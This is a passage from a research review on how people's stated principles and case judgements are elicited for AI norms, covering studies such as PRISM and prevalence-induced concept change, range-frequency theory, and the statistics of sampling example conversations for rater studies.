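The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. In the interviews, 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and 89% thought the final graph was fair. The cards are far more specific than single words. For example, "honesty" could become separate cards about admitting the limits of the evidence, avoiding misunderstanding, and being true to oneself.

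However, the method introduces other influences on people's answers. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers had it make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been agreeing with a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model can bias the results. They also chose the three situations, and people's answers about those reveal little about the values they would bring to a task like debugging code.

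Klingefjord and colleagues checked whether the values applied beyond the situation they came from. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards from their own situation and 38.3% of the cards from the other two. This is encouraging, but the software had selected cards similar to the participant's own, so the cards shown from other situations were the ones most likely to fit. More abstract cards also pass this test more easily, and they are less useful to a developer.

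### What 1,500 people wrote

The closest thing to a study with no examples comes from PRISM, whose participants wrote what they wanted from an AI before talking to any of the models. Their instructions were to imagine giving an AI its core principles and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned.

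| Value | Share who asked for it |
| --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 19% |
| Caution about its own claims | 18% |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people named. These figures are approximate, since two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. Most participants who asked for truthfulness simply wrote something like "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant had different things in mind:

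- presenting every side and letting the user decide
- relying on experts and citing reliable sources
- using findings that have been through peer review or fact-checking
- admitting uncertainty
- telling unpopular truths, even at the expense of political correctness

Someone who wants the expert consensus on vaccines and someone who wants every side presented are both asking for truth, but a developer could easily satisfy one and annoy the other.

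People also wrote conditions that a choice between two responses would miss. Some wanted a chatbot never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", and others wanted different behaviour around children. They disagreed on some points, such as whether an AI should seem human. Of the roughly 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't, a split that averaging their opinions would hide.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 of PRISM's conversations and found that 12 of the chatbot's responses contained factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. This is a good argument for asking about principles, because people who want the truth can't always recognise it. A developer who learns only from their choices may train a model to make convincing errors.

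### Stated priorities and actual ratings

The principles people state are less useful if they don't match how those same people judge actual responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 1,396 PRISM participants and 29,347 responses. Before their conversations, participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety, creativity and reflecting their values. The paper examined whether people who cared more about a quality also gave higher ratings to responses that had more of it.

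The answer depended on how they measured the quality. They first used features of the text that a computer can count, such as numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases expressing caution for safety. On average across seven qualities, a person's priorities had almost no bearing on how much these features affected their ratings (an estimate of 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08).

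The researchers then measured each model by how other participants had perceived it, and this time the estimate was 0.93 points, clearly above zero. People who put factuality first tended to prefer models that others found factual. The link disappeared when the researchers mismatched priorities and qualities, for example by pairing factuality with creativity. This suggests that people weren't just favouring models that were good at everything.

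So the first test failed largely because most of the text features had little to do with what people perceived. A developer who turns "be factual" into something a computer can count may therefore reward the wrong thing. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Length also had the strongest link with ratings of any feature, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, although the survey had not asked about it.

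People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their stated relative priorities among the seven qualities had no detectable relationship to the weight they gave length. Adding those priorities to a statistical model also didn't detectably improve its predictions of which of two responses someone would prefer. A principle such as "keep it short" may therefore be more useful to a developer than a ranking of helpfulness, safety and creativity.

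How much a quality matters also depends on the conversation. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice, or marked it as not applicable. In unguided conversations, they marked "values" as not applicable 21% of the time and presenting different viewpoints 19% of the time. Almost anyone can say how important it is for an AI to reflect their values, but this quality is often irrelevant to a practical request, such as asking for a recipe.

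A mismatch between people's ratings and their principles isn't always a mistake, because ratings in PRISM mostly express preferences, while principles can express norms. The study also can't show that length itself caused the higher ratings, because nobody varied the features experimentally.

### Two choices or a written prompt

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that compared choices and written instructions as ways of telling an AI what someone wants. In it, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum of money or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote a prompt explaining how an AI should choose for them, and made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices from either the earlier choices or the prompt.

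| What Claude saw | New choices it predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Just two choices were as informative as a prompt if they were hard or came from a set designed to reveal departures from the standard theory of rational choice. Two easy choices weren't enough, which fits the argument that researchers learn more from hard cases.

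The prompts Claude wrote did about as well as the full set of choices, so the information can be put into words, but people found that difficult. The gap between people's own prompts and their choices was larger for those who often departed from the standard theory, and not significant for those who never did. People may be able to describe simple preferences well enough, but they may need to make choices to convey complicated ones.

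Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Choosing between lotteries is very different from setting norms for AI. Participants were choosing only for themselves, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Past choices should be a good guide in those conditions. A written principle might work better in a new kind of situation, where there are no similar choices to copy, but the experiment didn't test that. It does suggest a useful procedure, in which a model drafts principles from someone's judgements and that person is asked to correct the draft.

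### Whether to trust the principle or the case

When someone's principle conflicts with their judgement of a case, a developer has to decide which to believe. Philosophers have argued about a similar conflict over free will. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described a universe in which earlier events and the laws of nature make everything inevitable. They asked some participants whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. They told others about a man in that universe who murders his family, and most said he was fully responsible.

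According to *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nichols and Knobe think that people's answers to abstract questions reflect their real theory of responsibility, and that strong feelings about a concrete case lead them to misapply it. If the same is true of the norms people express for AI, developers should trust the principles people state over their reactions to examples, especially upsetting ones.

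The philosopher Kimbrough replies in *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* that Nichols and Knobe haven't shown the concrete answer is mistaken just by showing that emotion plays a part in it. This seems right, because distress at a case can distort someone's judgement but can also draw their attention to something their principle left out.

In *Abstract + concrete = paradox* (2008), Sinnott-Armstrong sees a wider group of conflicts between abstract and concrete judgements and expects them to share an explanation. If so, they will probably also appear in norms for AI. For example, people may agree that a chatbot should respect an adult's decisions, but want it to argue with a particular man who plans to stop taking his heart medicine.

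Knobe's later review, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, concludes that people's judgements are steadier than early experiments suggested. That helps anyone who wants to measure them, but people could still give one stable answer to the abstract question and another to the concrete one.

Neither a participant's principles nor their judgements about cases should automatically take priority. If the two conflict, a developer can show the participant the conflict, and the participant may add an exception to the principle or change their mind about the case. Participants who see only principles or only cases don't get that opportunity.

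### The cases people already have in mind

The main weakness of the case for principles is that people think of examples even when nobody shows them any. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on research into political opinion, which found that people often hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the time. So people asked for a principle will call for accuracy if they have just read about a chatbot inventing court cases, or for fewer refusals if they have just had a request refused.

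PRISM's open answers show signs of this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" and think that media coverage and people's familiarity with AI probably influenced them. Five people mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The question also gave professional assistance and storytelling as contexts in which an AI might behave differently, and people who wanted behaviour to vary by context often mentioned those two.

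An open question also makes it hard to interpret what people leave out. Only 2% of people asked for privacy, but many of the other 98% probably care what a chatbot does with their secrets. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may not mention things they take for granted. A developer who treated the answers as a complete list would miss some of the norms people hold most firmly.

Asking people about specific principles solves that problem but frames their answers in another way. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a study of principles for AI, people rated principles from two constitutions one at a time. Their ratings showed no significant preference for either set, and factuality ranked tenth out of 20, although it had been an important factor when people chose between whole constitutions. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a survey in four countries, found that the principles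 people valued most also varied with the country and the AI system's purpose.

Defenders of open questions can fairly reply that the examples people think of are at least their own. A group of 1,500 people will think of more situations than a small team of researchers, and no company can leave out the ones it finds awkward. This helps when a developer doesn't yet know what people care about. But people who follow the same news will often think of the same cases, and because nobody records those cases, researchers can't correct for an unrepresentative mix.

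Right after participants write a principle, researchers could ask what situation they had in mind and record the answer. If someone wrote "always cite your sources" while thinking of homework, the developer can ask whether they would also want the AI to cite sources in a wedding speech.

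## Do surrounding examples change people's judgements?

The examples in a study might only affect which of people's existing norms a researcher records, or they might change the judgements themselves. Which of these happens depends partly on how settled people's judgements are before the study. Researchers can correct an unrealistic mix of examples by reweighting the cases afterwards, but this doesn't correct judgements that the examples have changed.

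### Stable and constructed judgements

The view that surroundings affect people's judgements owes much to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who wrote in 1995 about the "construction of preference". According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which applies the idea to AI feedback, people build a preference when asked, from whichever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Slovic's early evidence came from gambling studies with Sarah Lichtenstein, in which people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

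Moral judgements might be more stable than the prices people put on gambles. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't help a poisoner presumably doesn't have to work this out afresh each time. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, note that moral psychologists generally assume people's judgements are fairly consistent, however researchers ask for them. Knobe's review of philosophical intuitions also suggests stability.

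Lemli and Landy tested this assumption with nine pairs of treatment programmes for an invented cancer. In each pair, one programme saved more patients and the other spared them an unpleasant symptom. Some participants chose between the programmes or rated them by how ethical it would be to fund them. Others saw a pair with one survival rate missing and filled in the rate that would make the two equally ethical. Leaving out ties, people favoured the more effective programme 60% of the time when they chose or rated, and 85% when they filled in the missing rate. These figures come from the 149 participants who passed a simple comprehension check, which about 40% failed.

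So moral judgements can depend on the task, even when the cases stay the same. In another experiment in the series, participants gave survival more weight when they saw the two programmes side by side than one after the other.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty participants to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants reported only 9% of these swaps. They may still have had preferences. Some may have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. People who lose track of such choices may still have firm views on a case like forged adoption papers.

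*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but are more likely to form them on the spot when the question is ambiguous, unfamiliar or about values, which are the cases supporters of hard examples most want to ask about. Unstable judgements can also affect the overall result. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But inconsistency can have many causes, and this analysis doesn't show that the surrounding examples were one of them.

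### When bad cases become rare

The experiment that bears most directly on stimulus sets comes from Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for scientific studies. An online sample had already rated the proposals, which the researchers used to sort them into three groups:

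- **Ethical:** participants list cities they would like to visit.
- **Ambiguous:** participants receive a plant that supposedly relieves itching but actually causes it.
- **Unethical:** participants lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

For half the students, each group of proposals made up about a third of the total throughout. For the others, the share of unethical proposals began to fall after the 96th trial and ended at about 4%. By the end, these students were more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start. The students with a steady mix did not change in this way. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that as examples of something become rarer, people expand their idea of it to include cases they would previously have left out.

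Levari and colleagues found the effect hard to prevent, but they tested warnings and payment only on judgements of whether coloured dots were blue. In Study 2, students who were told that blue dots would become less common still started calling purple dots blue. In Study 3, telling students to stay consistent didn't help, but also offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent students made the estimated effect about 30% smaller than with no instruction. Warnings might work better for ethical judgements, because people can remember why they approved a proposal more easily than a shade of purple.

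Study 5, which also used dots, tested the reverse. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the borderline ones blue. This is the closest parallel to a participant who sees more and more red-teamed conversations, but no study in the series tested such an increase with ethical proposals.

### Whether the effect is universal

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is general to how people categorise things. They cite research on body size, where it appeared in judgements of women's bodies but, by their account, not of men's. This exception may be narrower than they suggest. According to its title, the 2024 study they cite found that young men's judgements shifted with the number of muscular bodies they saw, though not with the number of thin ones.

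Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, first with an even mix and then with one category making up 10% of the examples. When they tested it on an uneven mix, it leaned towards the common category, the opposite of what Levari's students did. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence probably isn't enough to produce the human effect. This result is useful for theories of categorisation, but it provides little evidence about how often the effect occurs in people.

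Age may matter too. Ammalainen and Eppinger's *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reports that older adults in particular seem not to be susceptible to the effect. Levari's student participants were about 20 on average, so a sample representative of the public might show a smaller effect.

A more serious complication is that the effect of rarity may depend on feedback. Radiologists and baggage screeners, who look for rare things, tend to become more reluctant to report them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) studied this with images of blood cells, some of them cancerous. Novices who began with feedback on every answer called fewer cells cancerous when the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%. When they then worked without feedback, the same fall had no clear effect. *The role of feedback in the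 low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, also found that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the reluctance to report rare targets is more consistent across studies than Levari's effect. They describe Levari's effect as robust only when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear standard of correctness. Most studies of AI norms meet these conditions, because a participant's view on how a chatbot should behave can't be marked wrong. But if an employer checks professional safety raters' labels against official answers and tells them about their mistakes, the raters may become less likely to flag anything as violations become rarer.

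### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory in the 1960s that can explain why a case looks worse among harmless ones. According to range-frequency theory, people judge something partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among the rest. For an example i,

J(i) = w × R(i) + (1 − w) × F(i)

Here, J is how harmful the example seems, from 0 to 1. R is its position in the range, which is its distance from the least harmful example divided by the distance between the least and most harmful examples. F is the share of the other examples that are less harmful, and w is the weight on R.

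Suppose we could score each chatbot response for harm, and the response of interest scores 50. Take w to be 0.5, and compare two invented sets of 11 examples:

- **Mostly harmless:** 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, **50**, 90, 100
- **Mostly red-teamed:** 0, 10, **50**, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100

In both sets, the response is halfway along the range, so R = 0.5. But it is worse than eight of the ten other examples in the mostly harmless set and only two of the ten in the red-teamed set. Its apparent harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 in the mostly harmless set and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 in the red-teamed set. If participants object to anything above 0.5, they will reject the response in the mostly harmless set and accept it in the red-teamed set.

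The theory also suggests a remedy. If the worst example in the mostly harmless set scored 250 instead of 100, R would fall to 50/250 = 0.2 and apparent harm would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as in a balanced set. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this idea in 2022 and found that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category also became more extreme, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. A few very serious cases might therefore keep judgements steady in a study of mostly ordinary use. The remedy may not work for a mostly red-teamed set, because it would require examples far less harmful than ones that are already harmless.

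Within any one set, a more harmful response always gets a higher J, so the theory predicts that surrounding examples never reverse the order of two responses. They should therefore affect rankings less than ratings when responses differ only in how harmful they are. But participants often have to weigh harm against something else, such as usefulness. If surrounding examples make harm seem smaller, participants may switch to ranking the more useful response first.

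### Order and framing

Order can matter even when everyone sees the same cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave trolley problems in different orders to professional philosophers and other people. Participants, including the philosophers, were more likely to judge the footbridge and switch cases alike if they saw the footbridge case first. In a 2015 study, philosophers were as susceptible to order as other academics, even after a pause in which they could consider different versions of the case. The effect was no smaller among those who said they already had a stable opinion. This suggests that choosing more thoughtful participants may not solve the problem.

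Geiser, Silver and Small (2022), in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, found a similar asymmetry in judgements of real people accused of sexual misconduct. They asked 1,168 participants how severely to punish the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The researchers treated Weinstein's actions as worse.

| Order | Punishment for Louis CK (0–10) | Punishment for Weinstein (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
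| Louis CK first | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Weinstein first | 5.5 | 7.6 |

Participants punished Louis CK more when he came after Weinstein, although a simple contrast effect would have made him seem less bad. The explanation in *Reluctance to Downplay*, the published version of the research, is that calling one wrong less serious than another can sound like making excuses for it. The paper reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. The asymmetry was larger for transgressions that seemed especially important to condemn.

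Framing experiments change the wording of a question but not the facts. In a 1981 example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over the other, a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. In 2014, a replication project called Many Labs reported results from 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total. The effect was clear, but roughly half its original size.

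Framing effects have replicated well, but they are weaker evidence about stimulus sets because nothing around the case changes. They do show that researchers should keep the instructions identical when comparing sets. Someone who thinks they are looking for failures may judge a response more harshly than someone who thinks they are helping to improve a product.

### What these effects predict

The effects predict different judgements of a borderline response, such as telling a nurse how much paracetamol is dangerous without asking why they want to know.

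| Effect | After mostly harmless conversations | After mostly red-teamed conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence-induced concept change (no feedback) | Stricter | More lenient |
| Range-frequency theory (same range in both sets) | Stricter | More lenient |
| Reluctance to report rare targets (with feedback) | More lenient | Stricter |
| Reluctance to downplay harm | Little change | Stricter |

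The constructed-preferences account implies that surrounding examples will matter most where people have no settled view, but it doesn't by itself predict which way they will shift judgements. Framing gives no prediction unless the two groups also get different instructions.

Levari's and Geiser's results conflict most clearly on the red-teamed set. Levari's suggest that people get used to bad behaviour and let the borderline response pass, while Geiser's suggest that people would feel uncomfortable calling that response acceptable just after condemning something worse.

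One possible explanation is the pace of the task. Levari's students made 240 quick decisions about proposals of about 25 words each, with no reason to compare them. Participants in the order experiments judged a few similar cases and could easily see how their answers would look together. If pace explains the difference, crowdworkers who label hundreds of conversations might become more lenient, while focus group members who discuss four might become stricter. OpenAI's participants, who reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each, fall in between. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

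The two tendencies could also cancel out. A study might then find the same average judgement in both sets even though the surrounding examples had affected most participants.

### Evidence from AI responses

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different sets of AI conversations and compared how they judged the same conversations. There also seems to be no direct test of whether safety raters' standards shift as violations become rarer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists order and anchoring effects among the difficulties of collecting feedback, but says they are best documented for recommender systems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit changes in a rater's state during a session.

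Some studies address this question only indirectly. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets as hate speech and as offensive language on separate screens. They called 46.6% of the tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a difference large enough to worry a developer. But the experiment changed only the order of the questions about each tweet, not the other tweets people saw.

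*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators preferred the second of two AI responses more often than the first, by 5.1%. They may have favoured the response they read last, or the second response may have come from a stronger model more often. In CoVal, participants rated ready-made criteria before adding their own, which may have anchored what they wrote.

Any context effect would add to people's ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each answer independently had a 20% chance of differing from the person's usual one (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Random changes like these mostly pull the split between two responses towards 50–50. A context effect would move people in a particular direction,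 so collecting more judgements on the same set of examples would not average it out.

Researchers may be able to run a first test on existing datasets, without collecting new ratings. Everyone in the smaller DICES sample rated the same 350 conversations. If the order varied between raters and was recorded, researchers could check whether a borderline conversation got harsher ratings after a harmless one or after a severe one. But since everyone saw the same conversations overall, this would test only the effect of recent examples. Many studies of annotators don't analyse order, and *Who and What?* (2026) acknowledges that it doesn't either.

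### The shared-item experiment

A better test would give people different stimulus sets that contain some identical items. It could work as follows:

1. Choose ten conversations as the shared items. Most should be borderline, with a few that are clearly fine or clearly bad, and some should raise everyday issues such as length or unnecessary warnings.
2. Build three sets of 40, each with the ten shared items and 30 others. The others are mostly harmless in one set, mostly red-teamed in another, and in roughly the proportions of real use in the third.
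3. Randomly assign each participant to one set, with the same instructions for everyone and no feedback.
4. Begin with ten of the other conversations, so that participants get a sense of the set, then spread the shared items through the rest at the same positions in every set.
5. For each conversation, ask whether the response is acceptable, which of two responses is better, and what the chatbot should do in cases like this.
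6. Compare the three groups' answers on the shared items only.

Because chance alone decides who sees which set, any reliable difference on the shared items must come from the surrounding examples. For a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

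Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points on a single item would take about 390 people per group, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,570. Averaging over the ten shared items would reduce these numbers. OpenAI's exercise had about 1,000 participants, nearly enough to compare three groups and detect a 10-point difference on one item.

Each participant should see only one set of examples. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the mix of images in one block affected how people judged images in the next. Participants should also judge each shared item only once. According to an abstract reproduced in Lewis's *More Wrong* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, and after 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoing they had already read about as less unethical than new examples.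 If participants judged the same items before and after a run of red-teamed conversations, researchers couldn't tell whether any leniency came from the conversations or from the repetition.

Researchers could also separate contrast from the reluctance to downplay harm by varying what comes just before a shared item. Half the participants who see the red-teamed set could read the paracetamol conversation right after a grave case, and the other half right after one of the few harmless ones. If the grave case makes people stricter while the red-teamed set as a whole makes them more lenient, both effects are present and the overall average would understate them.

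What a developer should do would depend on the results. If none of the answers to the shared items differed by more than a few points, correcting the proportions would be enough. If ratings of acceptability shifted but choices between responses and stated norms didn't, participants would probably be using the word "acceptable" differently while wanting the same behaviour, so the developer could rely on the choices. If the stated norms shifted too, correcting the proportions wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to decide which set of surrounding examples to trust.

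A difference between the groups wouldn't show which group is right. For a norm about everyday use, the case for using the realistic set is strongest, because it resembles the conditions in which the norm will apply. But people who have seen many attempts at misuse may know something that others don't, such as how often an innocent-looking question is part of a longer attempt to cause harm. Researchers could check for this by telling everyone the same facts about misuse before they start. If the groups still disagreed, the disagreement would be harder to explain by differences in what people knew.

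## How far do judgements carry over to examples nobody was shown?

Even if surrounding examples had no effect on people's judgements, a developer would still have to decide what those judgements imply about other cases. Participants might judge 20 medical prompts, but users will send millions of others. If most participants want the AI to include a warning when answering those 20, the developer needs a reason to think they would want one for the rest.

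A pollster who samples people at random can calculate how far off the result is likely to be. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the same reasoning applies to a sample of examples.

### One example per category

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether jurors find children less believable than adults. She films one child and one adult giving the same testimony, and shows 300 people one film or the other. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment like this has an effective sample size of one, however many people watch the films, because it compares one particular child with one particular adult. If the child speaks confidently, the researcher can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of age.

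In some early experiments, child witnesses seemed less credible than adults. Others found no difference, and some found that children as young as six seemed more credible. In 1989, Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses, and had seven mock jurors rate each one (294 jurors in all). Credibility varied much more within each age group than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had depended on which child and which adult the researchers picked.

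Using two witnesses of each age helps less than one might expect. If age makes no difference, both children will still seem more credible than both adults, or the reverse, one time in three. If age does make a difference, a single pair can show the opposite of the true difference, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. They put the chance of this at about 11% for two groups of witnesses whose credibility overlaps by half. Recruiting more jurors increases the risk of drawing either false conclusion, because a misleading difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample.

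Psychologists often miss this problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed people at three universities a description of an invented study in which one man and one woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions. The man got directions 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the invented researcher concluded that gender affects whether people help. Some recipients read about a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", while others read about Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. The table shows the share who pointed out that the study needed more men and women.

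| Who replied | Read "male" and "female accomplice" | Read the names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 faculty members | Under 15% | 63% |
| 72 graduate students | Under 10% | 46% |
| 106 undergraduates | 0% | 8% |

An AI study might conclude that people want more caution about medical questions than legal ones. If it used only one prompt of each kind, say one about chest pain and one about a parking ticket, an accurate conclusion would be that people wanted more caution about the chest pain prompt than the parking ticket prompt, and few readers would generalise from that.

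Differences between groups of people may not carry over to other examples either. In the DICES data, Black raters were about twice as likely as White raters to rate as unsafe a conversation that alluded to lynching. This is good evidence of a difference on that conversation, but a claim about racist content in general would need many such conversations.

Wells and Windschitl are less worried about experiments that show everyone the same example and vary something else. If two groups judge the same conversation under different instructions, any reliable difference in their judgements must come from the instructions. But the researcher still doesn't know whether the instructions would have the same effect on other conversations.

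### Examples as a random factor

Statisticians call a factor random when the items in a study stand for a larger population, and fixed when the researcher cares only about those items. Psychologists nearly always treat participants as random. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn traces the argument for choosing examples that generalise to unchosen ones back to Coleman in 1964, and a more influential version to Clark in 1973. Judd, Westfall and Kenny revived it in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and described the problem in their subtitle as "pervasive but largely ignored".

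Wolsiefer explains that when researchers ignore differences between examples, their results apply to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same examples.

The size of the problem depends on how much examples differ. Suppose P people each rate the same S examples. If both the people and the examples are random samples, the variance of the overall average is

Var(average) = σ²(people) / P + σ²(examples) / S + σ²(residual) / (P × S)

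The first term is there because some people are stricter than others, and the second because some examples get higher ratings than others. The third covers everything else, such as one person's dislike of one example. The standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the true one, is the square root of the total.

If all three variances equal 1 and 1,000 people rate 10 examples, the variance of the mean rating is 1/1,000 + 1/10 + 1/10,000 = 0.1011. Nearly all of that comes from the examples. The standard error is about 0.32 points on the rating scale.

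| People | Different examples | Examples per person | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.03 |

Doubling the number of people barely changes the standard error, which would still be 0.32 with a billion people. Doubling the number of examples cuts it to 0.23. The first, fourth and last rows of the table all use 10,000 ratings, so they would cost about the same if researchers paid per rating.

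The usual method is to average each person's ratings and calculate the standard error from how much those averages vary from person to person. This ignores the differences between examples. In the first row, it gives a standard error of about 0.03, which is right for a claim about those 10 examples but nearly ten times too small for a claim about examples in general.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, has a similar ceiling. If the number of examples stays fixed, adding participants often raises power only to a limit below 100%. Their rule of thumb is that if a study has 300 participants and 10 examples, or the reverse, adding 10 to the smaller sample usually raises power more than adding 10 to the larger one, provided people and examples vary about equally. They cite a research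 field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge.

A developer can use many examples without tiring participants, because they don't all need to see the same ones. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* reports that detecting small effects may take more than 100 examples, but that long sessions can lower the quality of people's answers. Judd and colleagues consider 30 people who give 15 responses each. The study covers 15 examples if everyone sees the same ones and 450 if everyone sees different ones, and the second design always has more statistical power. A compromise is to split participants into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 examples, which covers 45.

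Psychologists may struggle to find 450 suitable photographs of faces, but a developer can easily find 450 prompts. If only one person judges each prompt, though, nobody can tell whether a low rating reflects a bad response or a strict participant. The developer learns what people want on average, but not which cases they disagree about.

Comparisons need fewer examples than averages do. Suppose a researcher shows each response with and without a warning, and asks how much the warning improves it. Some prompts may get higher ratings whatever the chatbot does, but this affects both versions equally and cancels out. Variation in the warning's effect from prompt to prompt still matters.

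Researchers can also reduce the error by making examples more alike. Judd and colleagues mention that researchers who study faces often edit out facial hair and other distinguishing features. The results are more precise but apply only to faces without those features. Likewise, researchers who correct the spelling in users' prompts and cut each one to a single sentence will learn less about the long, muddled prompts that people also send.

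### When researchers pick the examples by hand

In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Yarkoni argues that researchers routinely draw broad verbal conclusions that their statistics don't support. They model differences between participants but rarely between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even though they clearly mean to generalise over those too. Yarkoni thinks this can greatly increase the number of false positives and is central to many of psychology's problems, including failures to replicate.

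One reply is that a random-effects model doesn't solve the problem when researchers picked the examples by hand, because the formula above assumes that the examples are a random sample from the population of interest. Suppose people want a warning in 30% of all medical conversations, but a researcher who is interested in warnings picks conversations in which one seems useful, and people want it in 70% of those. An estimate from 10 such examples will be around 70%, with a wide margin of error. Using 1,000 would leave the estimate around 70% and narrow the margin enough to exclude the correct figure of 30%.

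Wells and Windschitl say that examples don't statistically have to be drawn at random to be treated as a random factor, and they point out that experimenters rarely draw participants at random either. In their view, the analysis tests whether an effect recurs across different examples.

Each side is right about a different claim. With hand-picked examples, the standard error estimates how much the result would change if the same researcher picked another set in the same way. This is useful because a result that depends on two odd prompts probably won't hold up even then. But the standard error leaves out any bias in how the researcher picks, so it usually understates the uncertainty of a claim about real use. That bias is hard to judge from published psychology research because, according to *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), psychologists usually select stimuli unsystematically and don't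 document how.

In that paper, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis reject the goal of generalising to unchosen examples. They think researchers should choose examples to make sure that an effect occurs for the proposed reason. They think five to ten well-chosen examples can be more than enough for this, and that researchers should report each example's result as well as the average.

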